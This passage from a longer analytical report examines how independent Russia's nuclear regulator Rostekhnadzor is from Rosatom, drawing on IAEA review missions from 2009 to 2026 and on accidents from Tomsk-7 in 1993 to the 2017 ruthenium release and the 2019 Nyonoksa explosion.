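Russian officials told the team that an amendment removing the articles about Rosatom was in progress. When a second team visited Moscow four years later, nobody had even begun to change the transport arrangements, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Russian Federation* (2013). Parliament had instead amended Law 170-FZ in 2011 so that the principles of Russian nuclear law included the regulator's independence and its separation from those who manage and use nuclear energy. The second team pointed out that Rosatom's transport role now contradicted Russia's own law as well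 as the IAEA standard.

Rostekhnadzor answered that it knew of no case in which the arrangement had affected safety or created a conflict of interest, and that any change was up to the state. Its point about safety was reasonable, because Rosatom could not issue a certificate without the agreement of Rostekhnadzor and the medical agency, which is a safeguard against Rosatom approving a doubtful cask for its own use. But the conflict of interest exists even if it has caused no harm, and a regulator that does not see it is unlikely to press the government to remove it.

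Parliament has amended the Rosatom law several times for other purposes, such as icebreakers and the Northern Sea Route. Establishing whether it has also acted on the IAEA's objection since 2013 would require checking the current wording of the five articles. Rosatom still has at least one unusual power, because it issues the permit for commercial operation of its own reactors, as it did at Kursk.

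The second team was more reassuring about safety rules. The 2007 law let Rosatom "agree" the rules that Rostekhnadzor enforces, which left open whether Rosatom had a veto. Rosatom could propose new rules and took part in several rounds of consultation, but Rostekhnadzor told the team that it initiated most new rules itself. Its chairman gave the final approval, and the Justice Ministry then checked and registered the text. Only the government, not Rosatom, could veto a rule, though Rosatom could still win arguments during the consultations, which often lasted years.

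### Staff and pay

About 1,500 of Rostekhnadzor's roughly 11,000 employees worked on nuclear and radiation safety in 2009. Gosatomnadzor had a little over 1,000 people in 1999, so the 2004 merger does not seem to have shrunk the nuclear inspectorate. But the inspectorate was short of senior specialists. Only about 85 people handled nuclear supervision and licensing at headquarters, while about 1,130 worked in the field.

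In 2008 Rostekhnadzor granted 1,610 licences and refused 26. The IAEA team doubted that headquarters had enough people to check the expert reviews behind so many decisions. The natural resources ministry was even shorter of staff, with only three of the six posts in its nuclear safety division filled. It had held recruitment competitions in 2008 and 2009, but the conditions it offered did not attract enough qualified specialists.

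The shortage was mainly due to pay, because the nuclear industry paid better than Rostekhnadzor. Many of the regulator's most experienced people were also near retirement or leaving for other reasons. Meanwhile, Rosatom was planning many new reactors, which need close inspection during construction.

Rostekhnadzor proposed higher salaries for its inspectors, but the Finance Ministry and the Labour Ministry rejected the proposal. It raised pay and recruited more people at headquarters, so most of the problem remained in the regional offices. In 2013, Russia was building ten reactor units and choosing or preparing sites for another eleven. Rostekhnadzor had set up new five-person inspection teams at three of the construction sites. The second team recommended that the government close the pay gap between the regulator and the operators, especially for inspectors.

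The government's refusal is important evidence about Rostekhnadzor's independence as well as its capability. Although the agency controlled how it spent its budget, it could not set pay for the people it most needed, and the same government owned the companies that were outbidding it for them.

### How SEC NRS reviews a reactor

Rostekhnadzor depends on outside experts for most of its technical judgement. In 2009, the company that runs the power plants told Rostekhnadzor each year which applications it expected to make and when it hoped for decisions. Rostekhnadzor estimated the hours of work and held a tender, which SEC NRS generally won. Rostekhnadzor's own specialists then wrote a list of technical questions about each application. SEC NRS studied the safety documents and answered the questions in a report, which Rostekhnadzor used to make its decision. For a new plant, the operator expected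 the review to take about seven months.

The first team considered SEC NRS competent, but Rostekhnadzor did not appear to test whether its conclusions were right. Rostekhnadzor checked that the report covered every question and reached clear conclusions, so headquarters might not have noticed a mistake about a cooling system, for example. The second team saw a big improvement. It said the staff had acted more like project managers than inspectors in 2009, but thought they could now guide and judge the experts' work. The two organisations had different pay scales, however, and the team warned that Rostekhnadzor might still struggle to get good enough people.

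Russia also changed how it paid for reviews. In 2009 Rostekhnadzor paid for reviews of the most dangerous sites, including power plants, from its own budget, while applicants paid directly for some of the others. The IAEA team welcomed the use of budget money because it helped keep the reviews independent. By 2013 the applicant paid the whole cost and chose the reviewer from a list of organisations licensed by Rostekhnadzor. Rostekhnadzor still set the questions and examined the results, and the second team was satisfied.

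The team was probably too easily satisfied. Making the applicant pay is a sensible way to fund reviews reliably, but letting the applicant choose the reviewer gives an institute that hopes to be chosen again a reason not to be the strictest on the list. The choice of institutes depends on how hazardous the site is, and few could review a whole power reactor, so Rosatom may have little alternative to SEC NRS in the most important cases. The problem is likely to be greater at smaller sites.

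### Access to plants

In 2009 the most urgent problem was Federal Law 294-FZ of December 2008, which protected businesses from excessive inspections. It would have limited Rostekhnadzor to one comprehensive inspection of a site every three years, lasting no more than 20 days, and one targeted inspection a year. Recent regulations also required the General Prosecutor's Office to agree to the annual inspection plan. A reactor can develop a dangerous fault in the three years between comprehensive inspections. The IAEA team assumed in its conclusions that Russia would remove the restrictions.

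Russia did so in 2011 by amending Law 170-FZ to introduce permanent state supervision, under which inspectors stationed at a site can inspect it continuously. The amendments also allowed annual inspections, and extra ones if, for example, someone reported a possible violation. A decree of April 2012 listed the sites under permanent supervision. The second team tested the system at the Novovoronezh power plant by interviewing four resident inspectors and reading the logbook of their findings, and concluded that they could inspect when they needed to. Rostekhnadzor still had to coordinate its schedule of targeted inspections with local prosecutors, but the resident inspectors made this much less of an obstacle.

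Permanent access can lead an inspector who spends years at one plant to see problems as its managers do. One inspector at Kalinin had been there for 34 years. Inspectors also signed off equipment tests and approved restarts after refuelling, which made them partly responsible for the operator's own quality control and gave them some reason not to find fault later with equipment they had approved. The first team thought inspectors spent too much time checking documents and too little watching people work. At the Moscow waste store, the inspectors had not brought their own instruments to measure radiation.

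By 2013 Rostekhnadzor was occasionally sending resident inspectors to other plants, and managers and outside experts were checking the inspectors' work. New rules made clear that inspections were not a substitute for the operator's quality control. Everyone the second team interviewed said objectivity was not a problem. Inspectors are poor judges of their own objectivity, so the visits to other plants are better evidence of improvement than the interviews.

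### Has Rostekhnadzor stopped Rosatom?

In 2009 the law capped Rostekhnadzor's fines and limited how long it could suspend work at a nuclear site. The first team thought these limits could prevent it from responding effectively to serious violations. Parliament later raised the fines, making those for organisations about ten times those for individuals. That makes it harder for a company to treat a violation as one employee's fault, but even a much larger fine may be small for a corporation of Rosatom's size.

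The published totals show little about how Rostekhnadzor has used these powers against Rosatom. It refused fewer than 2% of licence applications in 2008, but the figures do not identify the applicants, and some companies may have corrected their applications to avoid refusal. In 2013 it imposed 49 penalties on organisations and 86 on individuals, but only for work with radioactive sources, which are common in hospitals and factories. The IAEA found in 2009 that Rostekhnadzor's regional offices published their inspections and penalties in different ways, and that few described the violations.

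The best test of Rostekhnadzor's independence would be a case like Mayak in 2003, when Vishnevsky refused a licence and reprocessing apparently stopped. A comparable refusal at a large Rosatom site would be strong evidence that the regulator is independent in practice, but the licence and penalty totals cannot show whether there has been one.

Rostekhnadzor's handling of liquid radioactive waste, which Russia pumps into deep rock at three sites, gives some idea of how it treats large sites. In 2009 the IAEA team looked briefly at the safety assessment for the Krasnoyarsk site and could not find a clear justification for the practice. By 2013 Rostekhnadzor's licences required the operators to revise their safety assessments and predict how the waste would behave, and the IAEA had organised a separate review by international experts. Rostekhnadzor let the pumping continue in the meantime, even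 though the case for its safety was incomplete. This was not necessarily weakness, because stopping would have left the operators with liquid waste to store at the surface, which has its own dangers.

The second case followed the Fukushima accident of March 2011, in which a tsunami caused meltdowns at a Japanese nuclear plant. Rostekhnadzor ordered operators to reassess the safety of power plants and research reactors under extreme conditions. The IAEA team called Rostekhnadzor's response timely and effective, but the order had not covered fuel plants, which include reprocessing works such as Mayak. The team suggested extending it to the major ones.

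### What remained open in 2013

The second mission lasted from 11 to 19 November 2013. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, who had been deputy leader in 2009, led a team of ten regulators from nine countries. The team found that Russia had fully carried out 10 of the 25 earlier recommendations. It closed another eight because Russia had made progress and the team trusted it to finish. The table shows the results that matter most for Rostekhnadzor's relationship with Rosatom.

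| Recommendation from 2009 | Result in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Remove the limits on inspections | Closed |
| Remove the time limits on safety reviews | Closed |
| Require regular safety reassessments of major sites | Closed. The law now required them at least every ten years. |
| Have enough staff to judge outside experts' work | Closed on trust, with a warning about pay |
| Secure money for safety reviews | Closed. Applicants now paid. |
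| Secure money for competent staff | Open |
| Plan the staff needed for new reactors | Open |
| Give transport approvals to independent bodies | Open |

Russia had made the most progress on problems that parliament or Rostekhnadzor could solve by changing the rules, and the least on those that required the government to spend money or take a power away from Rosatom. Rostekhnadzor had asked for the money, which suggests that the main obstacles were higher up in government, not simply complacency at the regulator.

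Jammal said Rostekhnadzor had become "an effective independent regulator" in an IAEA press release (2013). The team's report more precisely described it as effectively independent of other federal executive authorities. This was true after it left the natural resources ministry in 2010, but the description doesn't cover Rosatom, which is not an executive authority, or the government as a whole, which could still veto the regulator's rules and refuse its requests for money.

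The first IRRS team had also been generous about Rostekhnadzor's independence. It wrote in 2009 that only a court could overturn the regulator's decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the powers Edict 724 gave ministers, unless a federal law exempted nuclear decisions. IRRS teams depend on their hosts for documents and interviews, and they seem better at finding missing procedures than at judging political pressure.

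### The 2026 mission

The next review of the whole regulatory system was planned for thirteen years later. Rostekhnadzor (2025) reported in September that its chairman, Alexander Trembitsky, had discussed the preparations with Karine Herviou, the IAEA's deputy director general for nuclear safety and security. In a later statement, Rostekhnadzor said a "full-scale IRRS mission" was planned for the last quarter of 2026.

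The mission ended with a press conference on 6 November 2026. The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the team had spent two weeks assessing how Russia regulates civilian nuclear and radiation safety. The length, subject and timing match the plan, so this was almost certainly a full IRRS mission and not a second follow-up.

Herviou said the mission had found Russia's compliance with IAEA safety standards to be fairly high, and she called Rostekhnadzor a "strong and competent regulator", according to the state broadcaster RT (2026), quoting the news agency TASS. The newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* (2026) reported that the team had identified five good practices and given Rostekhnadzor recommendations. A search found neither the IAEA's own statement nor the text of those recommendations.

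Herviou's praise carries some weight because she runs the IAEA department responsible for safety and spoke in public. But it was brief, and it reached readers through Russian state media, which had an incentive to choose the most flattering lines. "Strong and competent" also describes capability, whereas Jammal had used the word "independent" in 2013. Still, one short quotation is too little to conclude that the IAEA has changed its view.

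The recommendations will be more useful than the praise because they should show whether Rosatom still approves its own shipments and whether inspectors are still badly paid. In 2013 the IAEA expected to deliver its final report about three months after the visit, and Rostekhnadzor told the team it would publish the report. On a similar timetable, the new report would come out in early 2027.

### The case for Rostekhnadzor and the case against

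Rostekhnadzor's defenders can point to its technical work. The IAEA praised its extensive use of international safety standards as early as 2009, along with its detailed records and its regular testing of its own managers. Russia also helps to write those standards. In December 2025 Alexey Ferapontov, Rostekhnadzor's deputy chairman, led the Russian delegation to a meeting of the commission that approves them, according to Rostekhnadzor (2025). (The IAEA has since chosen him as a deputy director general, Kommersant (2026) reported.)

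Russia also keeps inviting reviewers, which a government with much to hide would be less likely to do. In January 2025 another kind of IAEA team spent more than two weeks at Novovoronezh at the government's request. The IAEA (2025) said the team found the operator committed to improving safety. The agency had reviewed the same plant in 2015 and the Leningrad plant in 2017, and Rosatom's newsletter reported that a new review of Leningrad was due in 2026. These visits are good evidence of openness at power stations but weaker evidence about Rostekhnadzor, because the teams examined how the operator ran its reactors.

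Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that Rostekhnadzor would win a serious dispute. The government appoints and can dismiss the agency's head, sets his pay, and owns the industry the agency regulates. In July 2026, Rosatom's director general led the Russian delegation at talks with the IAEA in Kaliningrad about the Zaporizhzhia plant, and Trembitsky attended as a member, according to Atommedia's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026). Their roles illustrated the difference in political rank, but a regulator had good reason to attend talks on nuclear safety, and being part of the delegation does not show that Rostekhnadzor takes orders on licences.

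Staff moving between the regulator and the industry is another common worry. Malyshev's appointment in 2003 was a clear case, and the pay gap gives inspectors a reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer. The IAEA teams did not publish figures on how many people moved in either direction, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. Some movement is useful, since a regulator needs people who know from experience how a reactor works.

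The two views are compatible. Rostekhnadzor appears to be competent at routine work, such as reviewing a design, inspecting a plant or supervising the start-up of a new unit. Rosatom usually wants that work done well too, because a badly built reactor is expensive and hard to sell abroad. It is less clear whether Rostekhnadzor could impose a long and costly shutdown in the rare case where safety required one but Rosatom and the government both opposed it.

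### Rostekhnadzor on the five tests

The ratings for 2026 rely heavily on the legal changes that the IAEA examined in 2013, and the new mission's recommendations could change them.

| Test | 2009 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the promoter? | Partly. It was under a different ministry, but the law also listed Rosatom as a regulator. | Partly. It reports to the government and approves the main safety rules, but Rosatom has kept some powers of its own. |
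| Able to stop work? | Weakly. The law limited its fines and suspensions. | Partly. Its legal powers are stronger, but their use against a major Rosatom site is unproven. |
| Own money and experts? | Partly. It had SEC NRS and paid for the most important reviews, but could not match industry pay. | Partly. SEC NRS remains a strength. In 2013 the pay gap was still open, and applicants chose and paid reviewers. |
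| Able to enter every site? | No. It had no access to weapons sites, and a new law threatened its access to civilian ones. | No. It has permanent access to the main civilian sites but none to weapons sites. |
| Able to publish its findings? | Partly. Its annual reports were online, but it gave few details of violations. | Partly. It adopted a policy on openness in 2013, but nothing guarantees that it can publish what the government would rather keep quiet. |

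Rostekhnadzor was already more open about publishing information than Gosatomnadzor, which restricted its annual reports from 1996. But in 2009 Rostekhnadzor's website had no list of power plant licences, and the IAEA team thought nuclear information was hard to find among the material on industry and the environment. Officials held four public hearings on new nuclear plants in the year before the mission, and Rostekhnadzor attended none. By 2013 it had a media office and was updating its website every week. These changes make routine information easier to find, but they would not protect a chairman as outspoken as Vishnevsky.

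## What does the accident record show about the Russian arrangement?

The IAEA teams mostly saw Rostekhnadzor doing routine work. Accidents are a harder test, because an honest account of one can embarrass the company, the regulator and the government. This section covers four events since 1991: an explosion at a Siberian reprocessing plant in 1993, a collapse at a reactor construction site in 2011, a cloud of radioactive ruthenium over Europe in 2017 and an explosion at a missile test site in 2019. For each, it describes who reported the event first, who investigated, what they published and who had to answer for it. None of the four happened at a working power reactor, and Russia's record with those is much better.

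### Tomsk-7, April 1993

At 12:58 on 6 April 1993 a tank exploded at the Siberian Chemical Combine in the closed city of Tomsk-7, now Seversk. The combine made plutonium for weapons and reprocessed spent fuel. Workers had been preparing a uranium solution, and organic material in it reacted with concentrated nitric acid. Gas from the reaction escaped into the hall and exploded, according to *Analysis and Prognosis of Radiation Exposure Following the Accident* (1994), by Vakulovski, Shershakov and colleagues from the Russian weather service. Radioactive material left through the broken walls, the ventilation system and a 150-metre chimney.

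The combine's director told the newspaper *Izvestia* that city radio had announced the accident within an hour, and regional television soon afterwards. *Izvestia* said this was perhaps the first time since 1949 that the public had learned of such an explosion almost at once. (Both statements are in JPRS (1993), a US government collection of translated press reports.) The weather service, which had to measure the fallout, did not hear about the explosion until 18:45, almost six hours after it happened.

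The first official figures were unreliable. The emergencies commission said the accident had contaminated 200 square kilometres, while Georgy Kaurov, a spokesman for Minatom, said 35. Kaurov also told reporters "we don't have a single curie" of released radioactivity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian Nuclear Accident*. The weather service's survey a few days later found about 100 square kilometres of contaminated land outside the combine, with 530 to 590 curies on it. That is slightly more than the 520 curies the tank held, according to the combine's own data. Measurement error could explain the difference, but only if nearly all the radioactivity in the tank had left the site.

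The tank held about 19 curies of plutonium-239, but Minatom told Finland's radiation authority that it had contained uranium and not plutonium. Plutonium made up only 0.02% of the radioactivity that the survey found outside. The ministry was right that the danger to the public was small. In Georgievka, the village most affected, Vakulovski and colleagues estimated a maximum external dose of 100 millirem a year, less than most people get from natural sources.

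A government commission investigated the accident. Within three days the deputy chairman of the State Committee for Emergency Situations said the presumed cause was a breach of work procedures. Other officials publicly disagreed with the ministry. The environment minister sent his own team to look for plutonium, and Alexei Yablokov, who chaired President Yeltsin's council on environmental policy, said the firefighters had received larger doses than the authorities admitted. *The Radiological Accident in the Reprocessing Plant at Tomsk* (IAEA, 1998) gives a 77-page account of the accident and the clean-up.

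The consequences for those responsible were slight. In 2001 a court ordered the combine to pay residents of Georgievka about $860 each, according to *Tomsk-7/Seversk*, a campaign group's profile of the site. Fourteen of the 26 claimants had died during the hearings, though that alone does not show that radiation harmed them. Alimov (2003) reported that people from other villages were still suing that year. Kudrik reported that local prosecutors opened a criminal case in 1998, but it was over officials' alleged misuse of about $200,000 of clean-up money. A search found no record of a prosecution over the explosion itself.

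Gosatomnadzor had little part in the public account of the accident, although on paper its mandate then covered military as well as civilian nuclear materials. A later incident, in 1999, at the combine's two plutonium reactors, which were running without a licence, suggests why. Gosatomnadzor told Bellona (1999) that it would wait for the findings of a commission set up by Minatom, the industry's promoter, which was in effect investigating itself. It would go to the General Prosecutor only if the commission failed to shut the reactors down.

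### The collapse at Leningrad II, July 2011

On 17 July 2011, steel reinforcement for the reactor containment collapsed at the Leningrad II building site near St Petersburg. The containment is the thick concrete shell meant to hold in radioactivity after an accident. The reactor was years from receiving fuel, so nobody was exposed to radiation. According to Ozharovsky's *Corruption* (2011), an article for Bellona, preliminary reports attributed the collapse to breaches of construction rules, and the builders had to dismantle at least 1,200 tonnes of steelwork.

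This site was within Rostekhnadzor's mandate. The agency had issued the unit's construction licence in June 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Construction starts on second Leningrad II unit*. Its inspectors had also found similar problems before the collapse. Its annual report for 2009 described uncertified reinforcement at Leningrad and 959 pieces of counterfeit reinforcement at the Rostov plant. The Rostov supplier lost its licence, and the Leningrad supplier paid a fine of 30,000 roubles (about $1,100).

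In December 2010 prosecutors halted work at Leningrad II for 40 days because of numerous violations, and a court upheld the order, according to Nuclear Heritage Network's *Leningrad NPP*, a page written by anti-nuclear activists. Vladimir Slivyak of the environmental group Ecodefense told Ozharovsky that Rosatom was under no outside control. He was exaggerating, since a regulator had found uncertified steel and prosecutors had stopped the work. The reinforcement still fell about seven months later, though there is no evidence that the steel caused the collapse.

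Less is known about what happened afterwards. The Lithuanian outlet Alfa's *Nuclear power plant that is under construction near Saint Petersburg tumbles down* (2011) covered the collapse on 26 July, drawing partly on a Belarusian news agency. A search found neither the first official announcement nor the results of any official investigation. Rosatom was dismissing people for corruption at the time, including the heads of 12 enterprises in six months, but no source connects those dismissals to the collapse.

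### Tracing the ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network of European radiation laboratories, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive metal forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split in a reactor. Laboratories in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway reported it the same day. The highest reading in Europe, at Zimnicea in Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one radioactive decay per second in six cubic metres of air. That level was harmless, but nobody had detected ruthenium-106 in the atmosphere since Chernobyl, and no country reported an accident.

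Scientists therefore had to work out the source from the measurements. The fullest attempt was *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, which Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues published in July 2019. They used more than 1,100 air measurements and about 200 measurements of fallout on the ground.

The filters held almost nothing unusual except ruthenium, whereas a damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances at once. This suggested that the ruthenium came from a plant where chemists had already separated it from the rest of the spent fuel. Hospitals use ruthenium-106 to treat eye tumours, but each source typically contains less than 10 million becquerels, so it would have taken at least 25 million of them to produce the release the scientists eventually estimated.

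Measurements in Romania then showed the cloud's direction. The country's several dozen monitoring stations changed their filters far more often than once a week, the routine elsewhere. The eastern stations detected the cloud on 29 September, and it moved west over the next few days. No station recorded it for more than three days, which indicated a short release, probably lasting less than a day. The cloud was also about 600 kilometres wide when it arrived, so it must have travelled a long way, which ruled out a source in Romania.

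The scientists then used a computer model to trace where the air at Zimnicea on 30 September had come from. They calculated paths at three-hour intervals, and two of these passed very close to the Mayak complex in the southern Urals, at a height of about 500 metres. If the ruthenium came from Mayak, it left between the evening of 25 September and about noon on the 26th (UTC). The Russian weather service's own report described winds at that time that could carry pollution from the southern Urals towards the Mediterranean.

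The age of the fuel came from a ratio between two forms, or isotopes, of ruthenium. About 15 stations also found traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, against 372 days for ruthenium-106. Once fuel leaves a reactor, both decay, but ruthenium-103 disappears much faster, so the ratio between them halves about every 44 days:

$$R(t) = R_0 \cdot 2^{-t/44}$$

Here $R_0$ is the ratio when the fuel leaves the reactor and $t$ is the number of days since then. The measured ratio averaged 0.00027. Masson and colleagues calculated that, if the source was ordinary spent fuel, it had left the reactor 530 to 590 days earlier. At 560 days, the ratio would have started at a little under 2. The French reprocessing plant at La Hague waits at least four years before it handles spent fuel, because younger fuel is so radioactive.

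Mayak had a possible reason to use young fuel. It had agreed to make a very strong, compact source of cerium-144 for SOX, a neutrino experiment in Italy. Cerium-144 loses half its radioactivity in 285 days, so Mayak could most easily have met the specification with fuel about two years old. The organisers cancelled SOX in February 2018 because Mayak could not make a strong enough source. Two months earlier, the experiment's leaders had told colleagues by email that "unexpected problems occurred" during purification at Mayak, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019).

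Modellers calculated that the 2017 release must have been about 250 terabecquerels of ruthenium to produce the readings (a terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second). That is far more than either estimate for Tomsk-7. Masson and colleagues put the ruthenium-106 released there at 0.52 terabecquerels, while the Russian weather service's figures from 1993 imply about 6. Reprocessing plants at Windscale in Britain in 1973 and at La Hague, twice in 2001, also leaked ruthenium, but in much smaller amounts than the 2017 release.

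The 2019 study concluded that the release happened in the southern Urals and that Mayak was a likely source. It cautioned that although the heaviest fallout was mostly within 20 kilometres of Mayak, there are also more monitors there. A French group tested soil at eight points around the complex and found high levels at only one, to the west-southwest, where the wind model predicts them.

In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020), a second team, Hopp, Zok and colleagues, examined a filter from Vienna. Stable isotopes of ruthenium do not decay, so their proportions still show what kind of reactor made them. The team found that the proportions on the filter matched fully used fuel from a Russian-designed VVER power reactor, not fuel used to make weapons plutonium. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from the VVER-440, one of those designs.

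### Russia's answer on ruthenium

On 9 October 2017, regional authorities in Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk denied any radioactive release. Six weeks later, the Russian weather service confirmed that it had found ruthenium in the Urals in late September. At the village of Argayash, near Mayak, the level was 986 times background, according to Proto Thema's *Russia reports radioactivity 986 times the norm after nuclear accident claim* (2017). The multiple overstates the severity, because the background is close to zero and the reading was lower than the highest in Romania. The day after the weather service's confirmation, Rosatom stated that none of its sites had had an incident.

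In 2019, Rosatom gave its fullest reasons for denying an accident at Mayak, in a reply quoted in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. It said that Rostekhnadzor and an independent international inquiry had inspected Mayak in 2017 and found no trace of an accident. It also said that a release of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms, but the monitors had recorded no such release, and that an independent laboratory had checked 250 employees and found no excess exposure. According to Rosatom, the cerium work between August and November 2017 had used only a concentrate with barely detectable traces of ruthenium.

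Of these specific claims, the one about the employees is the hardest to dismiss. A hot gas released through a tall chimney might have missed most of the workers and the nearest soil, but this is a guess, because nobody has described the accident. The claim about inspections is weaker. The Rostekhnadzor inspector went to Mayak in November 2017 and told the inquiry that he saw no anomalies from a month earlier, according to a report in *Science* cited by Hopp and colleagues. By then at least about six weeks had passed since the release, and a short leak may not leave visible damage.

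The inquiry did not clear Mayak either. The Russian Academy of Sciences set it up, and it met in January and April 2018, so it is unclear which international inspection in 2017 Rosatom meant. Its members agreed that about 100 terabecquerels had been released. Jean-Luc Lachaume, a French nuclear regulator who presented evidence to the inquiry, told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region, but the Russian members disagreed. Officially, the inquiry found the data insufficient, and Lachaume did not expect a final report.

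Its Russian chairman, Leonid Bolshov, accepted the measurements but not the conclusion. He pointed to low contamination in the soil around Mayak and thought a satellite with a nuclear battery might have burned up in the atmosphere. The satellite theory does not fit the evidence, because mountaintop air held less ruthenium than valley air, no satellite had gone missing, and the short-lived ruthenium-103 would have decayed long before re-entry. The low soil contamination is a better objection, but the winds, timing and isotopes together outweigh it. Mayak was very probably the source. The link to the cerium project is plausible but less certain.

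Nobody in Russia has had to answer for the release, because officially it did not come from a Russian site. It also has no official rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7, because the IAEA assigns no rating until the country concerned reports an event. Lachaume thought the release would probably rate 4 or 5, compared with 7 for Chernobyl. Any count of serious accidents based on official ratings will therefore omit it.

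### Nyonoksa, August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. The Defence Ministry at first announced two deaths and did not say where the victims had worked. Rosatom then reported five deaths, and the director of the research centre where the victims had worked released their names, according to Carnegie Endowment (2019). Automatic monitors recorded higher radiation at six of eight locations within minutes. By the next day, pharmacies in two nearby towns were reporting a run on iodine tablets, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' timeline.

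Rosatom's statement of 10 August was also the first official hint that the test was nuclear, so in this case Rosatom told the public more than the ministry did. The statement mentioned "isotopic power sources", and officials offered no other description, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. Outside experts suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

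Four stations of the organisation that monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty had detected the explosion. In the following days, four other stations in the network, hosted and run by Russia, stopped sending data on radioactive particles in the air, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, put the number at five. Russian officials first blamed a signal failure. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reports that the Foreign Ministry later argued that Russia had no obligation to share the data. At least one station was transmitting again by 20 August. The second explanation makes the first hard to believe, but it does not prove that anyone switched the stations off.

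### Did the regulator's mandate make a difference?

| Event | In the regulator's mandate? | First public word | Who investigated | What came out | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsk-7, 1993 | On paper | City radio, within an hour | A government commission | Presumed cause, fallout survey, IAEA report | The combine paid small damages |
| Leningrad II, 2011 | Yes | Not established | Not established | A preliminary cause | Nobody, as far as a search could find |
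| Ruthenium, 2017 | Yes, if the source was Mayak's civilian reprocessing | A laboratory in Milan | Rostekhnadzor, an Academy inquiry, foreign scientists | Weather data and foreign studies, but no final report from the inquiry | Nobody |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | No | The Defence Ministry | Not disclosed | A death toll and a brief description | Nobody publicly |

Military secrecy explains part of this table. The regulator had no authority at Nyonoksa, so no civilian inspector could ask what had exploded or check the radiation figures. Any nuclear-armed state would hide the design of a new missile, but hiding how many people had died and leaving residents to guess whether they needed iodine are harder to justify.

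But secrecy did not depend on whether the work was military or civilian. The most open of the three radiation cases was at Tomsk-7, a weapons complex in a closed city, and the least open involved fuel from civilian power stations. The year of the accident probably mattered more than the type of work. In 1993 ministers, presidential advisers and newspapers argued publicly about the Tomsk-7 accident, and Minatom could not control the story. By 2017 the weather service was the only official body that contradicted the denials, even in part. The explosion at Tomsk-7 was also harder to deny than the invisible leak in 2017.

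The mandate allowed a Rostekhnadzor inspector to enter Mayak, which did not happen at Nyonoksa. The public learned of his visit mainly from Rosatom, which cited it as proof of innocence, and from a journalist's account of what he had told a closed meeting. An independent regulator could have published its own report, with the plant's monitoring data, so that others could judge it.

### The better record of the power reactors

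A search found no event above INES level 3 at any Russian power reactor since 1991, but it also found no complete list of ratings. Nor did it find figures on unplanned shutdowns over time, which would show whether routine operation has become more reliable. The European monitoring network makes the accident record more credible. Its laboratories detected faint traces of iodine-131 across Europe in January 2017, so they would very probably have noticed a large release from a damaged reactor. They could have missed a serious fault if the containment kept the radioactive material in.

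IAEA operational reviews are favourable too. In October 2021 a three-person IAEA team checked how Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom subsidiary that runs the power plants, had responded to a 2018 review of its headquarters. The company had strengthened its internal safety oversight, its monitoring of maintenance and its reporting of minor events. It still had to do more to prevent severe injuries and deaths among workers, and to finish improving the guidelines for severe accidents.

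The IAEA team that visited Novovoronezh in January 2025 looked at units 4 and 6. It praised a control-room display that shows the risk of hydrogen igniting inside the containment during a severe accident, and suggested that staff more consistently use tools for preventing human error, improve the quality of maintenance and report worn or faulty equipment more reliably. These are ordinary findings for a working plant. The IAEA cautions that such a mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor an assessment of a plant's overall safety.

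A leaked draft, apparently by Russian state agencies, surfaced in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. It listed ways the country's reactors were vulnerable to natural and man-made disasters (Digges, 2011). Rosatom denied any part in it, while Bellona thought Rostekhnadzor might have helped write it. The draft's origin remains uncertain, but if state agencies did write it, officials were franker with one another than with the public.

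### How much a handful of cases can prove

Even a perfect record over 35 years is weak evidence about the risk of a severe accident. Russia has had between about 28 and 38 power reactors in operation since 1991, or roughly 1,100 reactor-years in total. If the true rate were one severe accident in every 370 reactor-years, or about one a decade across today's fleet, most people would find it unacceptable, yet Russia would still have had a 5% chance of getting through the whole period without one. With very good safety, at a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the record would most likely have been the same.

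The four accidents cannot show that Rosatom's structure makes Russian sites more dangerous. Tomsk-7 happened 14 years before the corporation existed, when Russia had a separate regulator. The four are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having gone badly, and a leak that Rostekhnadzor found early and made a plant repair would never have become famous.

The accidents are better evidence about openness, because officials had many chances to publish or withhold information in each case, and some of their statements can be checked against independent measurements. Minatom was wrong about the plutonium in 1993, and the Defence Ministry's first death toll in 2019 was too low. Officials have maintained their denial about the ruthenium, although two scientific studies suggest it is wrong. Neither Gosatomnadzor nor Rostekhnadzor publicly corrected the ministry or the corporation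 in any of these cases. Vishnevsky did publicly correct the ministry over spent fuel imports, but he had left office by 2003.

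## How do Rosatom and Rostekhnadzor act abroad and at Zaporizhzhia?

Inside Russia, Rosatom and Rostekhnadzor answer to the same leadership. Abroad, Rosatom needs licences from regulators that Moscow does not appoint, which makes them more independent of Rosatom than Rostekhnadzor is. But a country building its first nuclear plant has few people who understand the reactor as well as Rosatom does, and it may need Rosatom's money, fuel and staff for decades. In Ukraine, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, Rosatom took over running it, and Rostekhnadzor has begun to license its reactors.

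### What Rosatom sells

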